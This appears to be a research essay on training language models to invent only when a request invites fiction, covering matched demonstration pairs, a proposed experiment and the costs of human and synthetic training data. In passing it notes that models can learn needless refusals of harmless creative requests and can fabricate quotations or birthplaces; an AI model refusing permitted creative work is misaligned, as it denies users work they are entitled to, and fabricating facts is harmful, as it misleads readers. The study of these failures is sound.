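This is evidence against the idea that one temperature must affect both kinds of request in the same way, but it is limited because it rests on 20 prompts and measures consistency instead of truth. A model that always gives Bergen as the biologist's birthplace would look perfectly consistent even if she came from Tromsø. Poems and capital cities also don't test the mixed cases.

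The comparison also starts from a model that has already been through SFT. In the Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, SFT removed much of the base model's variety, so a model that keeps the SFT model's variety may not have much.

In principle, SFT could produce the same pattern. Writers all give the same capital for a country but write different poems, so a model that imitated them perfectly would give consistent capitals and varied poems. It would do worse on facts that the writers knew but it didn't, because temperature would affect its guesses.

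### Demonstrations that teach the difference

If writers always invent at the right times, a model that copies them closely enough will do so too, by the proof of Foster and colleagues. The practical difficulty is that a model has to work out which feature of the request the writers were responding to. Requests can differ in style as well as in whether they invite invention:

| | Invention not invited | Invention invited |
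|---|---|---|
| Plain style | A catalogue entry on the real biologist | A catalogue entry on an imaginary biologist, for a board game |
| Vivid style | A lively introduction to the real biologist | A short story about an imaginary biologist |

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 demonstrations, of which 480 are plain and factual, 480 are vivid and fictional, 20 are plain and fictional, and 20 are vivid and factual. A model that invents whenever the style is vivid will do the right thing on 960 of them, but it will also make things up in lively biographies. If the dataset has 250 of each kind, the same habit is right only half the time, so learning to invent only when the task calls for fiction would improve the model's results much more.

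Matched pairs of prompts make the contrast clearer. In one pair, both prompts supply the biologist's record and ask for a few vivid sentences, but one is for a museum's website and the other is for a novel loosely based on her life. The museum demonstration ends after "fills a book", while the novel demonstration has the same sentences and then adds the saying about the sea.

Suppose the model initially gives the start of the quotation a probability of 50% after either prompt. By Li and colleagues' formula, the novel's demonstration raises the score for that start by 0.5, and the website's lowers it by 0.5. The two prompts share a subject, a record and a style, so changes that act through those features roughly cancel out, while changes that act through the words "website" and "novel" remain. Over many varied pairs, the model should learn to associate made-up quotations with an invitation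 to invent rather than with vivid writing. This is a prediction from the formula, not a measured result.

A pair teaches only the difference between inventing and not inventing. To teach degrees, writers could answer the same request with four levels of permission:

1. Keep strictly to the record.
2. Add plausible weather and scenery.
3. Imagine whole scenes, but no quotations.
4. Write fiction loosely based on her life.

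The second level would allow "at dawn", the third would also allow a conversation on the quay reported without quotation marks, and only the fourth would allow the saying about the sea. But users seldom state so clearly what they permit, so other sets would have to signal it through what the text is for, such as a memorial plaque, a tourist leaflet or a retirement speech. The writers would first have to agree on what each of these permits.

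The factual halves of the pairs also need to rely on facts that the prompt supplies or the model already knows, or they may teach the model to guess. Needless refusals in the fictional halves could also do harm, because they can lead the model to refuse other creative requests, as probably happened in Becker and colleagues' work.

### Measuring invention and fabrication together

To test SFT directly, researchers could train four copies of one base model. The first would learn from ordinary demonstrations and the second from the same number of matched demonstrations. The third would learn from the matched demonstrations and then from judges' comparisons of its own answers to the same prompts. The fourth would get additional matched demonstrations instead of the comparisons, to show whether extra training alone could explain the third copy's results.

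Researchers would then give all the copies new pairs of prompts with the record supplied. For the factual half, they would count answers containing any claim the record doesn't support. For the fictional half, they would count answers containing invented events and have readers judge whether the inventions improved the story.

A test of whether a model has learned when to invent would need to measure how often it invents in both factual and fictional writing. A model that never invents gets a perfect score on the factual half and fails the fictional half. A model that adds a made-up quotation to half of its answers, whatever the request, hasn't learned the difference at all, while one that adds it to 90% of stories and 10% of factual introductions has learned most of it.

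Some prompts should contain misleading words. "Tell me the true story of her life" is a request for facts despite the word "story", while a request for an encyclopedia entry on a town that doesn't exist invites invention, even though it sounds factual. The researchers should also repeat the factual half without the record, for famous and obscure people, and run everything at several temperatures. Checking the claims at each temperature would show whether the consistency that Meta found comes with accuracy.

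If the fourth copy does as well as the third at every level of permission, good examples are enough to teach this skill. If the fourth copy handles plain biographies and free fiction but confuses the levels between them, and the third doesn't, the lack of grades is the more likely problem. If copies trained only on demonstrations stay within a supplied record but make up birthplaces when they have no record, they have learned when invention is welcome but not how to recognize when they don't know something.

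## What it costs to write the examples

To teach a model by demonstration how much to invent, developers need examples for many kinds of text and several levels of model knowledge. They can pay experts to write the examples or to compare the model's own answers, or they can have a language model do most of the writing or comparing.

### How the numbers multiply

Writing the examples gets expensive because the combinations to cover multiply. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a dataset covers five degrees of permitted invention, from none to free fiction, and 40 kinds of text, such as obituaries, plaques, toasts and tourist leaflets. Suppose it also covers three levels of model knowledge, because a good answer about a person depends on whether the model has learned a lot, a little or nothing about them. That makes 5 × 40 × 3 = 600 combinations, so developers would need 6,000 demonstrations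 to have ten of each.

Writing 6,000 examples costs $150,000 if each takes half an hour and the writers earn $50 an hour. Having experts compare two of the model's answers to each of 6,000 prompts costs $15,000 at the same hourly rate, if each comparison takes three minutes.

Every further distinction multiplies the number of examples needed, so a second language would double it. A model can generalize between combinations, so developers may not need examples of them all. But 6,000 isn't an excessive number. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about that many demonstrations in *WebGPT* for a single kind of task, in which people answered questions with a web browser and cited their sources.

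Part of the work also goes out of date when developers switch to a new base model. The kinds of text stay the same, but what the model knows changes. If a quarter of the demonstrations no longer match its knowledge, rewriting those 1,500 costs another $37,500, plus the cost of finding them. Comparisons can go out of date too. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a reward model can become stale during RL, because the language model starts to write answers unlike those in the original comparisons.

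### How long writing and judging take

Measured gaps between writing and judging times are smaller than the tenfold gap assumed in the made-up figures. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's researchers timed trained labellers, who took about 2.5 minutes to read a short passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. With the reading included, a demonstration takes about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 4.

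The researchers had labellers judge up to three pairs after one reading, which cut the time per comparison to about 2.3 minutes. They briefly tried the same approach with demonstrations but dropped it because they feared that summaries written in quick succession would be too similar.

Professional work takes far longer. *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, with expert-made work products. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert takes 404 minutes on average to complete a core GDPval task, and reviewing takes 109 minutes. These are test materials rather than SFT demonstrations, but they show how long a careful expert answer can take. At $50 an hour, the 404 minutes would cost about $337.

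| Work | Writing | Judging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of short passages, including reading | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.6 |
| Expert work products in GDPval | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 3.7 |
| Made-up figures above | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 |

How long a judgement takes depends heavily on the material. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took a little under a minute per judgement, and about five more minutes to explain it aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult requests.

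Those annotators took only 36 seconds longer with a fuller procedure that included marking specific passages. The researchers then made an extra comparison from every passage an annotator disliked, so each pair of answers yielded an average of 10.4 comparisons instead of one. An editor could mark a made-up quotation the same way to show the model which words were at fault. However, ten comparisons based on one person's reading contain less independent judgement than if ten people had each read the answers separately.

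Demonstrations also need quality control. OpenAI often had a second labeller give detailed feedback on the first one's work. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), researchers hired online workers to write demonstrations and added three screening questions to every fifteen real ones, such as how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". These questions catch careless workers, but not writers who make up a plausible quotation.

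### Published prices

Raghavendra and colleagues note that developers of leading models seldom disclose what they pay for human data, so most published prices come from research projects. Besides Raghavendra and Lee's teams, two more groups give figures: Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*

| Item | Price | Basis |
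|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50 to $1.00 | 2021 estimate cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human comparison | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues, from a 2023 price list |
| Human comparison | $0.10 to $0.70 | Liu and colleagues, estimate for their own project, 2025 |
| Human comparison | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues, from crowd-worker costs reported in 2022 |
| Model-judged comparison | $0.06 | Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 at 2023 prices |
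| Model-written demonstration | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o, February 2025 |
| Model-judged comparison | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o, February 2025 |
| Model-written and model-judged comparison | $0.01 to $0.02 | Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 |

None of the human prices is for an expert writer. Raghavendra and colleagues say Lee's team spent the $0.67, but the team calculated that figure from Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. Banerjee and colleagues divided an earlier project's crowd-worker costs, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. They used the low end of the result, which covers only labour.

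The cheapest human comparisons in the table also cover the easiest questions. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. The team prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide, and didn't count its own members' unpaid work in the cost. Only about 4% of the data concerned creative writing. Five minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour would cost $4.17, about six times Liu and colleagues' highest price.

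Quick judgements may also be less useful. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that people had checked with different degrees of care. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they had notes on the task and on what users wanted, and by 3.2 when they followed a full protocol, with search engines and other tools for checking facts. Developers would probably need that slower kind of judgement for text that has to be true as well as lively.

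Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the total revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI by the reported computing costs of the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenue comes from all the companies' customers, but the computing costs leave out failed experiments and every other model, so the ratio probably overstates the relative cost of human data.

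Zhu and Kang's example of the model MiniMax-M1 depends on an assumed price. Its developers used about 140,000 examples in RL and spent about $500,000 on computing. At an assumed $100 per example, human-made data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per example, the data would cost almost three times as much as the computing. The two costs are equal at about $3.57 per example, so human data would cost more than computing at the $25 assumed for an expert's demonstration, but less at any of the crowd-work prices in the table.

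### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 100 to 20,000 examples each. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, models usually did better when a larger share of the examples were comparisons. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters spent on SFT. The cost of these two datasets depends on the price of each kind of example:

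| Price of a demonstration and a comparison | 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons | 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 and $1 | $6,250 | $35,000 |
| $25 and $2.50 | $40,625 | $387,500 |

The larger dataset has only a third more comparisons but twelve times as many demonstrations, so nearly all of the extra money goes on demonstrations that brought no clear improvement.

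Skipping SFT also worked badly. Base models often answered mathematics problems with a bare number or phrase, and DPO, which penalizes large departures from the starting model, did little to teach them to show their steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15% to 20%. A little SFT helped more gradually on instruction following.

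In their main experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues treated demonstrations and comparisons as equally expensive. When they varied the price ratio, demonstrations were the better purchase only for small budgets or when demonstrations cost much less than comparisons. If the same pattern held for calibrated creativity, a developer with $150,000 could do better with 1,000 demonstrations and 50,000 comparisons than with 6,000 demonstrations. But 1,000 demonstrations would average fewer than two for each of the 600 combinations. The researchers also didn't measure creativity or fabrication, so their tests wouldn't show whether a model had started telling the same story every time or making up quotations.

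### Human or synthetic data

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data that cost the same. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, first by SFT on the preferred answers and then by DPO on the full comparisons. A small open model wrote the synthetic conversations, and a larger one judged each pair of answers 32 times. Another model judged how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers.

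For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human comparisons for helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and buying more helped little. Olmo 3 7B's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data limited the improvement, since every example came from the same small model and the same judge.

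Models trained on up to $1,000 of human data performed about as well as they had before that training. At $13,000, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than the best version trained on synthetic data. The researchers tested no helpfulness budgets between these amounts, so human data may match synthetic data for much less than $13,000.

In summarization, human data never caught up, and small amounts of it made Qwen 2.5 7B worse. The model's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 comparisons, and recovering took about 6,000 comparisons, which cost $7,800.

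Lee and colleagues had also found that model judgements could replace human ones. People liked summaries from models trained on AI feedback as much as those from models trained on human feedback. In helpful conversations, however, the reward model trained on AI judgements predicted people's choices 68% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human judgements.

In Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic pipeline, generating all the helpfulness data cost $15.56, while judging it cost $1,052.67 because a larger model read each pair 32 times. At these prices, developers can afford to sample many answers and keep only the best. The study doesn't show how well this works for stories or biographies, since it didn't measure creativity or fabrication.

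### Paying for disagreement

To check their automatic judge, Banerjee and colleagues had two of the paper's authors choose the better answer in 50 pairs for each task. The two agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summary pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries. With only 50 pairs per task, either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

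Reliable judgements are more expensive when judges disagree more often. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and judges make independent mistakes. If two judges agree 80% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time, and a majority of three is right 96% of the time. If they agree only 60% of the time, each is right about 72% of the time, and it takes seven judges for the majority to be right 90% of the time. At $2.50 per judgement, seven judgements on each of 6,000 pairs cost $105,000. That eliminates most of the saving over written demonstrations, although those would need reviewers too.

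Collecting more votes doesn't help when people want different things. If six editors in ten would allow "at dawn" in a museum's introduction to the biologist, a majority vote would always allow it. A model that copied the ten editors' own demonstrations might add it 60% of the time, but neither result shows whether the museum wants such details.

A "perfect" dataset therefore needs an agreed standard first, because without one nobody can say which examples are wrong. The five degrees of invention and 40 kinds of text make 200 cases to settle. If five editors spend half an hour on each, the discussions cost $25,000 before anyone writes a demonstration. The editors then have to write down their decisions, check whether new writers apply them the same way, and revise the parts that cause confusion. Developers also need this standard for comparisons and rubrics, and can keep it when they change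 the base model.

Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest that the standard is worth paying for. They trained some models on HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistants' answers using explicit guidelines, and others on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit scores. The HelpSteer3 models improved as the budget grew, while the SHP models ended up worse than before training. The lack of guidelines may not be the only reason, because SHP also consists of forum comments rather than assistants' answers.

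### Letting a model write the drafts

Developers who want better examples could have a model draft them and pay experts only to correct the drafts. Drafting is cheap. For *Writing-RL* (2025), a project on long-form writing, researchers paid $608.71 in API fees for reference answers from four models.

The time needed for review limits the saving. *Counting the Bandages* works this out for GDPval, where GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes and graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If experts could fix the other 61% of drafts instantly, the process would be 3.56 times as fast as writing from scratch. If they had to redo those drafts completely, each task would take about 360 minutes instead of 404, a saving of only 11%. Applied to the $150,000 dataset, these two cases give costs of about $42,000 and $134,000. A better model's drafts would need fewer corrections,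 but as long as an expert reviews every draft at the same pace, the process can't be more than 3.7 times as fast as writing from scratch.

Those figures also assume that reviewers catch every mistake. If 10% of 6,000 drafts contained a made-up detail and reviewers caught 80% of them, the dataset would still contain 120 drafts with fabrications. Nakano and colleagues found that judging the accuracy of an answer without references is hard even with a search engine, and often takes expertise. They had their model collect references so that labellers didn't have to do independent research. Developers could likewise have the drafting model work only from a supplied record, so that reviewers can check a quotation by looking for it there.

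Demonstrations that rely on a model's memory are harder to check. Even a true draft can teach guessing if it contains facts that the model in training doesn't know. A human reviewer can't see this in the draft, but a program can test for it, as Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite does. The drafts can also pass on their author's habits, such as refusing harmless requests for jokes or reusing plots, and a reviewer who reads one draft at a time may not notice the repetition.

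A small amount of human judgement can improve a lot of machine work if developers use it to guide the models. When Liu and colleagues had language models filter comparisons without human guidance, the reward model's score rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. They then showed the labelling models similar pairs that people had already judged. When they combined this with human curation, the labels matched the original human ones on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective pairs. By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues found little benefit in simply mixing human and synthetic examples in one training set.

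Experts could guide demonstrations in a similar way by writing a few hundred, with notes on which details they allowed and why. Each new request to a drafting model would then include the most similar of these examples. This should work best for details the notes clearly allow or rule out, such as made-up quotations in biographies. Whether to allow "at dawn" is more subjective, and on subjective pairs Liu and colleagues' best method still disagreed with the human label about one time in six.
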